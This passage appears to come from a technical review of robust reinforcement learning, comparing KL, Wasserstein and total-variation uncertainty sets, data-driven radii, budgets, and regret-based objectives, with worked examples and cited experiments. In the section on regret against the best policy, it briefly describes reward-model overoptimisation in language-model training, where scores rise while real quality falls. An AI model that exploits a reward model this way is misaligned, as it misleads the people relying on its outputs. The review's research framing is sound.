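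The size of that rise depends on the radius. For a fixed radius, each extra unit of loss raises the worst case by the probability that the adversary assigns to the disaster. The worst case rose by 807.5 for 950 extra units of loss, so that probability averaged 0.85. The adversary therefore makes the disaster the most likely outcome, although the nominal model excludes it. If the ball allowed only 1 per cent of the probability to reach the disaster, the rise would be 9.5. The rise under KL is zero at any radius, whereas the rise of 807.5 under $W_1$ is mainly due to a very large ball.

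In another comparison, the paper makes the $W_1$ ball large enough to contain the whole KL ball. This guarantees that the $W_1$ measure is at least as pessimistic as the KL measure, so the comparison checks the mathematics but doesn't show which set gives better decisions.

KL sets can also exaggerate the probability of a disaster that does appear in the data. Shen and colleagues warn that these sets tend to give extra weight to the samples with the worst outcomes and may overfit to outliers. If one in 100 recorded trips ended in a freak accident, a KL radius of 0.05 allows the probability of that accident to be as high as about 5.5 per cent.

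The first paper's worked example shows that a large fall in value can leave the action unchanged. An agent can sprint across a bridge at a cost of 1 or crawl at a cost of 20. Reaching the other side earns 100, and falling loses 1,000. Crawling always succeeds in the nominal model, but sprinting succeeds only if conditions are benign, to which the agent assigns probability $\alpha$. The agent uses a $W_1$ ball that shrinks as the agent becomes more certain about the conditions, and it starts to sprint when $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.983.

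An agent with no uncertainty set would switch at the same point, although Ganguly and Křetínský present this as a safety switch. Without the set, sprinting is worth $1{,}100\alpha-1{,}001$ and crawling is worth 80, so the two are equal at $\alpha=0.983$. At $\alpha=0.99$, the nominal values are 88 for sprinting and 80 for crawling, and the robust values are 26.4 and 18.4. The adversary can make the agent fall as easily when it crawls as when it sprints, so both actions lose the same amount and their ranking doesn't change.

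The companion paper also simulates 4,000 episodes of a drone crossing a canyon in unknown wind. The planner whose ball shrinks as it learns about the wind was about as safe as one that always assumes the largest ball, and it earned more. It differed little from a planner that maximised expected return. Ganguly and Křetínský explain that the expected-return planner already avoids severe dangers when its beliefs are accurate, and they expect a bigger difference when its beliefs are wrong. Their simulation doesn't test that case, which is the one robust methods are designed for.

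### Simulated robots

In continuous control, an agent sets quantities such as the torque at each of a robot's joints, and researchers often test robustness by changing the robot's physics after training. *DR-SAC* (2025) adds KL uncertainty sets to soft actor-critic, a standard method that also rewards randomness in the policy, and trains the agent offline, from a fixed dataset. Across five environments, the robust version achieved up to 9.8 times the average reward of the ordinary version under perturbations.

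This is evidence that KL sets can help in continuous problems, but the ratio is the largest result, so typical gains may be much smaller. The ratio can also be large because the ordinary policy nearly fails, since rewards of 98 against 10 give the same ratio as 4,900 against 500. The baseline has no uncertainty set, so the ratio doesn't show how KL compares with $W_1$ or TV.

Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026), in *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add robustness after training, starting with a policy and a learned model of the robot. At each step, the agent uses the model to simulate possible plans, and an adversary shifts every predicted next state in the direction that lowers its estimated value. The limit on the length of each shift corresponds to the radius of an uncertainty set.

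This set is smaller than a $W_1$ ball of the same radius because the adversary in this experiment can't shift any prediction by more than the radius. A $W_1$ ball limits only the average distance that probability moves, so at a radius of 0.06 an adversary could move 1 per cent of the probability six units, perhaps far enough to make the robot fall. The set in this experiment therefore represents many small prediction errors but no rare, large ones.

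Herremans and colleagues tested the method on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and Reacher, a simulated arm. They changed the hopper's torso mass and friction, and the arm's damping and gear ratio. For each of five training runs, they averaged the return over 20 episodes. The robust planner's return fell less than the original policy's under every kind of change they tested, including two changes at once.

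Testing the planner without an adversary shows how much of the gain comes from robustness. In many cases, planning improved the results only when it included the adversary. On Reacher, ordinary planning accounted for a significant part of the improvement, so comparing the robust planner only with the original policy would exaggerate the benefit of the uncertainty set.

Herremans and colleagues compared several values of a size parameter $r$ for the hopper, where the radius in their formula is $r^2$. When torso mass changed, a larger set generally improved robustness, with similar results at $r$ values of 0.045, 0.06 and 0.075 and a decline at 0.12. This decline may come from bad predictions rather than over-caution, because larger shifts take the simulated robot into states that the learned model predicts badly. To limit this problem, the method stops a simulated plan when several copies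 of the model disagree too much. Without that safeguard, the robust planner did worse on Reacher than the original policy.

They tuned $r$ by starting at 0.01 and increasing it until performance in the unchanged environment collapsed, then tightened the limit on disagreement and repeated the process until robustness stopped improving. If they judged robustness with the same physical changes used in the final tests, the results are somewhat optimistic. Still, limiting the loss in the unchanged environment is a sensible way to put different sets on a common scale, and researchers could tune a KL method the same way before comparing the two methods.

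### When the test suits one of the sets

Even with matched radii, which set performs better can depend on the test. The robot described earlier refuses its bridge job but attempts its doorway job with a TV radius of 0.095, and does the opposite with a KL radius of 0.05. The nominal and break-even success rates are 0.99 and 0.90 for the bridge, and 0.60 and 0.50 for the doorway. If a success is worth the same in both jobs, the robot loses nearly the same amount under the nominal model with either set, 0.09 with TV and 0.10 with KL.

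One way to change the system is to make an extra 9.5 per cent of all attempts fail. Another is to lower each job's success rate as far as a KL radius of 0.05 allows.

| Test | Success rate on the bridge | Success rate at the doorway | Robot that makes both correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal extra failures | 0.895 | 0.505 | TV |
| Equal KL divergence | 0.945 | 0.443 | KL |

In each test, the other robot gets both choices wrong. A paper that reported only one of these tests could make either measure look clearly better, depending on the test. The result would hold for that kind of change, but it would not show that the winning set is better when the kind of change is unknown.

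The cliff experiments favour $W_1$ and TV over KL in the same way. These experiments are useful to a designer who thinks the nominal model may have missed an outcome. If that outcome is impossible, they measure needless pessimism. Sets based on distances between states suit changes in a robot's mass or friction, because such changes usually shift each next state slightly. A test that changes how often recorded events occur, such as a winter with more icy days, is closer to what a KL set represents.

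Researchers can avoid designing the shift themselves by testing on data from a later period. Neufeld and Sester trained on Apple's daily share returns from January 2010 to September 2018, sorted into four classes from strongly negative to strongly positive, and then predicted the class of each return over the next few months. A robust policy with a $W_1$ radius of 0.1 was right 28.72 per cent of the time, compared with 23.40 per cent for the nominal policy. The most common class changed from slightly negative returns in training to strongly negative returns in the test period.

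The test period contained only 100 returns, and the percentages correspond to 27 and 22 correct predictions out of 94. Random guessing among four classes would get 23.5 correct on average, with a standard deviation of 4.2. Always predicting a strong fall would have been right on about 29 per cent of days. The shift was real and was not designed to suit a Wasserstein ball, but a difference of five predictions is too small to show that the robust policy handled it better.

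## How can a designer choose a set that protects without needless caution?

Researchers picked most of the radii in these experiments by hand. When the nominal model is estimated from data, a designer can instead derive the radius from the number of observations, so that the set shrinks as data accumulate.

### How many trials does the risky action need?

In the safe-or-risky decision, the risk is worth taking if its success probability exceeds 0.55. Suppose the designer has tried it $n$ times and found a success rate of $\hat p$. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that this estimate is far from the true probability $p$:

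$$\Pr\big(|\hat p-p|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives the radius

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40}{2n}}.$$

An interval of this radius around the estimate contains the true probability at least 95 per cent of the time. If the estimate is 0.60, the interval stays above the threshold once the radius is below 0.05, which requires

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 40}{2\times 0.05^2}\approx 738.$$

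The radius shrinks from 0.136 after 100 trials, when the agent plays safe, to 0.043 after 1,000, when it takes the risk. The number of trials needed to justify the risk grows with the inverse square of the margin between the estimate and the threshold, so halving the margin to 0.025 raises it to about 2,950, and a margin of 0.01 needs about 18,400. An agent can therefore stay cautious for a very long time when two actions are nearly equal, but with a margin of 0.01, playing safe gives up only 0.02 per decision.

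The figure of 738 trials assumes that the estimate is exactly 0.60. If the true probability is 0.60, the estimate will be lower about half the time, and the agent will then play safe. The agent needs about 1,870 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of taking the risk.

In a full MDP, the designer needs a radius for every state and action. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow, in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, give one that covers the true model everywhere at once with probability $1-\delta$. For $S$ states, $A$ actions and $N$ observations of a given state and action, the largest allowed sum of absolute differences is

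$$e=\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\ln\frac{S A\,2^{S}}{\delta}}.$$

The TV radius is half of this. With 20 states, four actions and 95 per cent confidence, a TV radius of 0.05 takes about 4,250 observations of each state and action, or 340,000 in total. Most of that comes from the term $2^S$, which is needed because the bound must hold for every group of next states.

These formulas assume that the deployed system is the same as the one that produced the data. A designer who expects the success probability to shift by up to 0.03 can add 0.03 to the statistical radius. The statistical radius itself then has to stay below 0.02, which takes about 4,600 trials. If the allowance is 0.05 or more, the agent will not take the risk, however much data the designer collects from the old system.

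### A guarantee on the return needs less

A set that contains the true model with 95 per cent probability is enough for a 95 per cent guarantee on the return. This coverage isn't necessary, though, because the robust value can be a valid lower bound even when the true model lies outside the set. For instance, if the true success probability is above the interval, the risk is better than the agent expected. A lower bound alone is therefore enough, and it needs 600 trials instead of 738.

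The reduction in the data needed is larger when there are more outcomes. In the coin game, a TV-robust agent that counts only the next payoff accepts the upward bet from 4 if the radius is below 0.123. Suppose the observed frequencies match those of fair coins. The designer then needs 351 throws to cover the whole distribution over eleven counts with 95 per cent confidence at that radius. But the bet's value depends only on the chance of winning, and a lower bound on that chance needs 99 throws. A simultaneous bound for all ten bets needs 175.

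Russel and Petrik, in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, build sets for full MDPs on this idea. They take a Bayesian approach, in which the designer starts with a prior distribution over transition models and updates it with the data. The result is a posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each model in the light of the data. For a state $s$, an action $a$ and a list $v$ of the values of the next states, let $b$ be the number that the true expected next value exceeds with posterior probability $1-\delta/(SA)$. The uncertainty set for $(s,a)$ then has to satisfy only one condition, which is that it contains some distribution $p$ with

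$$\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')\le b.$$

The adversary can then push the expected next value down to $b$ or lower, so the robust calculation is pessimistic enough for this state and action with probability $1-\delta/(SA)$. The chances of failure over all $SA$ pairs add up to at most $\delta$. If the one-step forecast is low enough for every pair, the forecast of the whole return is also low enough.

For a known $v$, a set with a single distribution is enough. In the safe-or-risky decision, the designer could replace the estimated success probability with the 5th percentile of its posterior, which the true probability exceeds with 95 per cent probability. With a uniform prior and a success rate of 0.60, this percentile passes 0.55 after about 270 trials, while the lower end of a 95 per cent credible interval passes it after about 375.

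The difficulty is that $v$ depends on the set, because the values of later states are themselves robust values. Russel and Petrik's algorithm, called RSVF, therefore works in rounds:

1. It starts with a guess for $v$ and builds the smallest ball that satisfies the condition for each state and action.
2. It solves the robust MDP with these balls, which gives new values.
3. If the balls don't satisfy the condition for the new values, it adds those values to a list, builds the smallest balls that satisfy the condition for everything on the list, and solves again.

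The rounds may never end, so after 100 of them the program switches to Bayesian balls that cover the true model. The method also needs the Bayesian setting, where the robust values are fixed once the data are fixed, and only the true model is uncertain. In the classical setting the data are random, so the robust values computed from them are random too, and the argument fails.

Russel and Petrik tested the method on RiverSwim, a small standard problem, and on a model of a growing population. They measured the gap between the best return possible under the true model and the return each method guaranteed. On RiverSwim with an uninformative prior, Bayesian balls that cover the true model did only slightly better than Hoeffding balls, while RSVF did much better. The prior for the population model was informative, so the covering balls also did much better than Hoeffding balls there, and RSVF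 did better still.

This error concerns the promised return, so it doesn't directly show how cautiously the policies act, but it does limit how much they can lose. If the promise is valid, the policy earns at least that much, so its shortfall from the best possible return can't exceed the error. In both problems, the promised return never exceeded the true one, although a 95 per cent guarantee allows it to in 5 per cent of cases. Even the smaller sets were therefore larger than necessary. RSVF also gives up some protection, because its bound holds only for the policy it returns, whereas a set that covers the true model gives a valid bound for every policy.

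### What happens as the data grow

A designer would also want the caution to disappear as data accumulate. *Robust Markov decision processes with data-driven, distance-based ambiguity sets* (Ramani, 2023) proves that it does for balls around the observed frequencies, provided that the radius shrinks to zero as the sample grows and that a small distance implies a small TV distance. The robust value then converges to the best value under the true model, and for large enough samples the robust policy earns exactly that value in the true system. The condition on the distance holds for TV, Wasserstein and Hellinger distances, and for the Burg distance, which is the KL divergence with its arguments swapped.

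In the safe-or-risky decision, the agent therefore eventually takes the risk if the true success probability is 0.60, which it would never do with a fixed radius of 0.06.

Ramani shows that, for a given finite sample, the robust value is with high probability a lower bound on the policy's true return. When radii are chosen to give the same finite-sample guarantee, sets that treat each action separately are the least conservative in the family Ramani studies, although researchers often recommend sets that link the actions within a state as less conservative. For any linked set in the family, a suitable choice of radii also gives a set with separate actions and the same robust optimal value. An apparent advantage of linked sets at equal radii can therefore be due to a difference in size.

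### Budgets for the adversary

Some errors don't shrink with more data. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes for Medical Treatment Decisions*, Zhang, Steimle and Denton plan when patients with type 2 diabetes should start each of several medicines. They take their transition probabilities from the records of a large population, but individual patients differ from the average no matter how many records there are.

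They give each transition probability an interval around its nominal value. Intervals alone would let the adversary push every probability to its worst limit at once, so they add an uncertainty budget. In each health state, the budget limits the total movement of the probabilities, with each movement measured as a fraction of the distance from the nominal value to the limit.

Suppose a patient's health next year will be good, fair, poor or very poor, with nominal probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and values of 10, 8, 3 and 0. The expected value is 7. If each probability may change by up to 0.1, the adversary lowers the first two and raises the last two by the full amount, and the value falls to 5.5. With a budget equal to two full changes instead of four, the adversary does best to move 0.1 from good to very poor, and the value is 6. If another treatment has a certain value of 5.8, the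 robust policy switches to it only without the budget.

Because each health state has its own budget, the set stays rectangular and the usual recursion still works. Zhang and colleagues report that the budget controls the trade-off between average and worst-case performance. In a decision with only two outcomes, though, a budget is equivalent to a smaller radius, since one probability cannot fall without the other rising. The designer still has to choose the budget. The method also keeps a probability at zero if its nominal value is zero, so it offers no protection against a complication missing from the records.

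### Shaping the set around the decision

*Learning Polyhedral Conformal Sets for Robust Optimization* (Chen, Zhou and Zhu, 2026) presents a method that lets the decision determine the set's shape. The paper addresses robust optimisation in general, where someone makes a single choice before an uncertain quantity such as demand becomes known. The method starts from conformal prediction, which uses the past errors of any forecasting model to build a set that contains the next outcome with a chosen probability. Conformal prediction requires only that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

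Ordinary conformal sets reflect how large the forecast errors are but not how much they affect the decision. Chen and colleagues use sets with flat sides and adjust the sides to minimize the worst-case loss of the resulting decision. Adjusting the shape on the data used to choose the set's size would make the set too small, so they recompute the size on fresh data, which restores the coverage guarantee.

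For a given coverage, this method tends to leave out the outcomes that would take the most caution to guard against. That is efficient if the designer wants a limit on the loss that holds 95 per cent of the time. It is less suitable if the remaining 5 per cent could include a catastrophe, because the set is likely to exclude it.

The method doesn't apply directly to reinforcement learning, because its sets contain outcomes, while a robust MDP needs sets of probability distributions. The risky action ends in either a win or a loss, so any set that contains its outcome with 95 per cent probability must include both, and the agent would always choose the safe action. The designer would instead need a collection of models, such as success rates measured at many sites. A new policy also changes which states the agent visits, so past and future data may not be exchangeable.

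### Keeping the set and changing the objective

A designer who is satisfied with the uncertainty set can still object to the maximin rule. Several alternatives keep the set but change the objective the agent maximises.

The best-effort rule of Abate and colleagues changes the least. It applies only when several policies tie for the highest robust value, and it picks one that no other policy dominates. One policy dominates another if it does at least as well under every model in the set and strictly better under at least one. Abate and colleagues prove that such an undominated robust-optimal policy always exists when the set is rectangular in state, and that finding it takes little more computation than solving the robust MDP. In the safe-or-risky decision, the rule matters only if the lowest success probability in the set is exactly 0.55. Both actions then have a robust value of 0.10, but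 the risky one is better under every other model in the set, so the agent takes it. The rule gives up no worst-case protection, but it doesn't reduce caution when there is no tie. If the lowest success probability is 0.549, the agent still plays safe.

Xu and Mannor go further and maximise a weighted sum of nominal and worst-case return,

$$\lambda\,R(\pi,\hat P)+(1-\lambda)\min_{P\in\mathcal P}R(\pi,P).$$

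With $\lambda=0$ the weighted rule is the maximin rule, and with $\lambda=1$ it is the nominal one. In the safe-or-risky decision, it takes the risk as long as the radius is below $0.05/(1-\lambda)$, so equal weights double the critical radius to 0.10. The agent then takes the risk if the set reaches down to 0.54 but plays safe if it reaches 0.45, whereas the maximin rule plays safe in both cases. But the guaranteed payoff can fall below the safe action's 0.10 by up to $0.10\,\lambda/(1-\lambda)$, so with equal weights it can fall almost to zero.

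The right value of $\lambda$ isn't obvious, so Xu and Mannor compute the best policy for every value at once and let the designer look at the whole trade-off curve. In their machine-maintenance example, the nominal policy has an expected cost of 16.79 and a worst-case cost of 29.28. The most robust policy raises the expected cost to 18.76 and lowers the worst-case cost to 25.68, changes of about 12 per cent each. Other policies lie in between.

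That example has uncertain costs but known transitions. When the transitions are uncertain, the best policy may have to remember the past. Suppose an agent can reach the same final choice by two routes. One option gives a certain reward of 5, and the other gives 8 nominally and 4 in the worst case. On the first route, the agent reaches the choice only in the worst case, because under the nominal model it gets a reward of 10 instead. It should therefore take the certain 5. On the second route, the agent reaches the choice under every model. If the nominal and worst cases have equal weight, the risky option totals 12 and the certain one 10, so the agent should take the risk. The usual recursion can't produce this policy because it uses only the present state, and the right action depends on the route the agent took.

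### Regret against the policy in use

Many organisations already have a policy and want to replace it only with a better one. The usual robust test compares the new policy's worst return with the old policy's best return. In an example from Petrik and colleagues, the new policy earns 1 more than the old one in a state where the model is exact. Both policies then act identically in a second state, where they receive either 10 or −10 depending on the model. The new policy's worst return is −9 and the old policy's best is 10, so the test rejects the new policy, even though it is better by 1 under every model.

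They propose comparing the two policies under the same model. If $\pi_B$ is the policy in use, called the baseline, the rule is

$$\max_\pi\min_{P\in\mathcal P}\big(R(\pi,P)-R(\pi_B,P)\big).$$

The baseline itself scores zero, so if the true model is in the set, the chosen policy can't do worse than the baseline.

In the safe-or-risky decision, the agent's choice depends on what it did before. If the baseline plays safe, the agent switches to the risk only if the whole set lies above 0.55, as under maximin. If the baseline takes the risk, the agent stops only if the whole set lies below 0.55. With a set from 0.45 to 0.60, it keeps its existing action. The rule protects against doing worse than the baseline, but it gives up maximin's guarantee on the return. If the baseline takes the risk and the true probability is 0.45, the agent keeps losing 0.10 per decision when playing safe would earn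 0.10.

The rule is also hard to compute. Even when the uncertainty set is rectangular in state and action, the adversary must use one model for both policies, which links its choices. Petrik and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard and that the best policy may need to randomise. Their approximation treats the transitions under the baseline's own actions as known exactly, which reduces the problem to an ordinary robust MDP. This is reasonable if the baseline produced most of the data, but otherwise it can leave the agent with a baseline whose weaknesses nobody has measured.

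In a simulation of an online system's customers, the approximation did much better than the usual robust test when there were few samples. It kept the baseline policy where the model was poor and changed it where the model was good. The nominal policy was sometimes considerably worse than the baseline. Petrik and colleagues also tested a problem of trading stored electricity, where the physics of the battery is well understood but prices are not. They applied uncertainty only to the ten price states instead of all of the roughly 1,000 state-action pairs, which greatly reduced the data required. A designer can limit uncertainty in this way under any of the rules, which removes caution without giving up protection against anything that might happen.

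### Regret against the best policy

A designer can also compare a policy with the best policy for each model. The policy's regret under a model is the extra return the agent would have gained by knowing that model in advance, and the designer chooses the policy that minimises the largest regret over the set. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) applies this rule to language models. Developers often train a language model to produce responses that score well under a reward model, which imitates human ratings. If training continues too long, the scores keep rising while the quality that people care about falls. In this application, the rewards are uncertain but the transitions are not.

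For a single prompt with two possible responses, let $g$ be the difference between their learned scores and $\delta$ the total amount by which the adversary may change the scores. If $\delta$ is at most $g$, the policy always gives the better-scoring response. If it is larger, the policy gives that response with probability

$$w=\tfrac12\Big(1+\frac{g}{\delta}\Big).$$

With more than two responses, the policy first gives probability to the closest competitors, then to lower-scoring responses as $\delta$ grows, which Wang and colleagues call water-filling. In the limit of large $\delta$, every response is equally likely. By contrast, with two responses, a policy that maximises the worst-case value over the same set switches to an even mixture as soon as $\delta$ exceeds $g$.

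The same formula applies to the safe-or-risky decision. Suppose the success probability may be anywhere within $\rho$ of 0.60. If the agent takes the risk with probability $w$, its largest regret is $(1-w)(0.1+2\rho)$ when the success probability is at the top of this range and $w(2\rho-0.1)$ when it is at the bottom. Setting these equal gives $w=\tfrac12(1+0.05/\rho)$ for any $\rho$ above 0.05. The table compares this with the maximin rule and with Xu and Mannor's rule at equal weights. The guaranteed payoff is the worst expected payoff over the set.

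| Radius | Maximin: chance of taking the risk | Guaranteed payoff | Equal weights: chance of taking the risk | Guaranteed payoff | Regret: chance of taking the risk | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 100% | 0.12 | 100% | 0.12 | 100% | 0.12 |
| 0.06 | 0% | 0.10 | 100% | 0.08 | 92% | 0.08 |
| 0.09 | 0% | 0.10 | 100% | 0.02 | 78% | 0.04 |
| 0.15 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% | 0.10 | 67% | −0.03 |
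| 0.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% | 0.10 | 58% | −0.19 |

The regret rule starts to change the policy at the same radius as maximin, but gradually, so a small error in the radius no longer causes a jump in behaviour. Its guarantee gets steadily worse as the set grows. At a radius of 0.30, the agent still takes the risk more than half the time, because playing safe would forfeit a lot of reward if the success probability were 0.90. The rule is a poor choice if the agent cannot recover from the bad outcome.

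Wang and colleagues prove that their regret policy earns at least as much true reward as the worst-case-value policy if the reward model ranks the responses correctly. This supports the regret policy less than it may seem to, because with a correct ranking the best policy is to trust the reward model completely and use no protection.

They also trained a small language model and measured its quality with a separate, stronger reward model. The regret method's best improvement over the initial model was 1.43, compared with 1.27 and 1.20 for two standard training methods without uncertainty sets, and 0.79 for the worst-case-value method. A simpler version of the regret method reached only 1.17. The best version enlarges the uncertainty set as the model moves away from its starting point and spreads the adversary's influence over several responses, so the gain over ordinary training depends on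 these additions as well as on the objective. They also used the stronger reward model to tune the settings, which probably makes the result somewhat optimistic, and no people judged the responses.

### Checking the critical radius

The designer can't tell from any of these methods whether the caution in a particular decision is sensible. A direct check is to find the model in the uncertainty set that causes it. The designer needs to do this only for decisions where a wrong choice would have serious consequences.

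The designer starts with the nominal policy, then solves the robust problem for a range of radii, scaling all the radii by a common factor, and notes the radius at which each important action changes. Going through the range in small steps is safer than testing only the two ends, because an action can switch and later switch back. If an action never changes, the designer should check whether the set includes any model in which the feared outcome can happen. A KL set doesn't if the nominal model gives that outcome zero probability.

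At each critical radius, the solver has already computed an adversarial model, which the designer should describe in terms that someone who knows the system can judge. In the delivery robot's adversarial model, the shortcut wrecks one robot in six. The nominal rate of 0.10 came from five wrecks in 50 crossings. If the true rate were one in six, the chance of five or fewer wrecks would still be 14 per cent, so the data don't rule this model out and the detour is a reasonable choice. With 50 wrecks in 500 crossings, the count would be four standard deviations below what a rate of one in six predicts, and the caution would need another justification, such as an expected change in the weather.

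In the coin game, the $W_1$ agent gives up the upward bet from 3 because of an adversarial model that ten independent coins can't produce. A designer worried only about bias would do better to replace the ball with a set containing only models that independent coins, biased or fair, can produce. Reducing the radius would also remove protection against biased coins.

The designer should also check the adversarial model as a whole, because deviations that are each plausible alone, like the bad steps in the corridor, may be very unlikely together. If they are, the designer should link the states in the uncertainty set rather than reduce the individual radii.

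The designer also needs to run the same check on decisions where the robust policy still takes the risk. If the critical radius is just above the chosen one and the model at that critical radius is plausible, the set is probably too small. Checking only the cautious decisions would push every revision towards a smaller set.

A designer who keeps adjusting the set until the policy looks right loses the statistical guarantee, for the same reason that Chen and colleagues have to recompute the size of their sets on fresh data. The designer should judge the set by whether its adversarial model could occur, before seeing how much return the cautious action gives up. If the designer changes the set after that, they need new data to check whether the promised return still holds.
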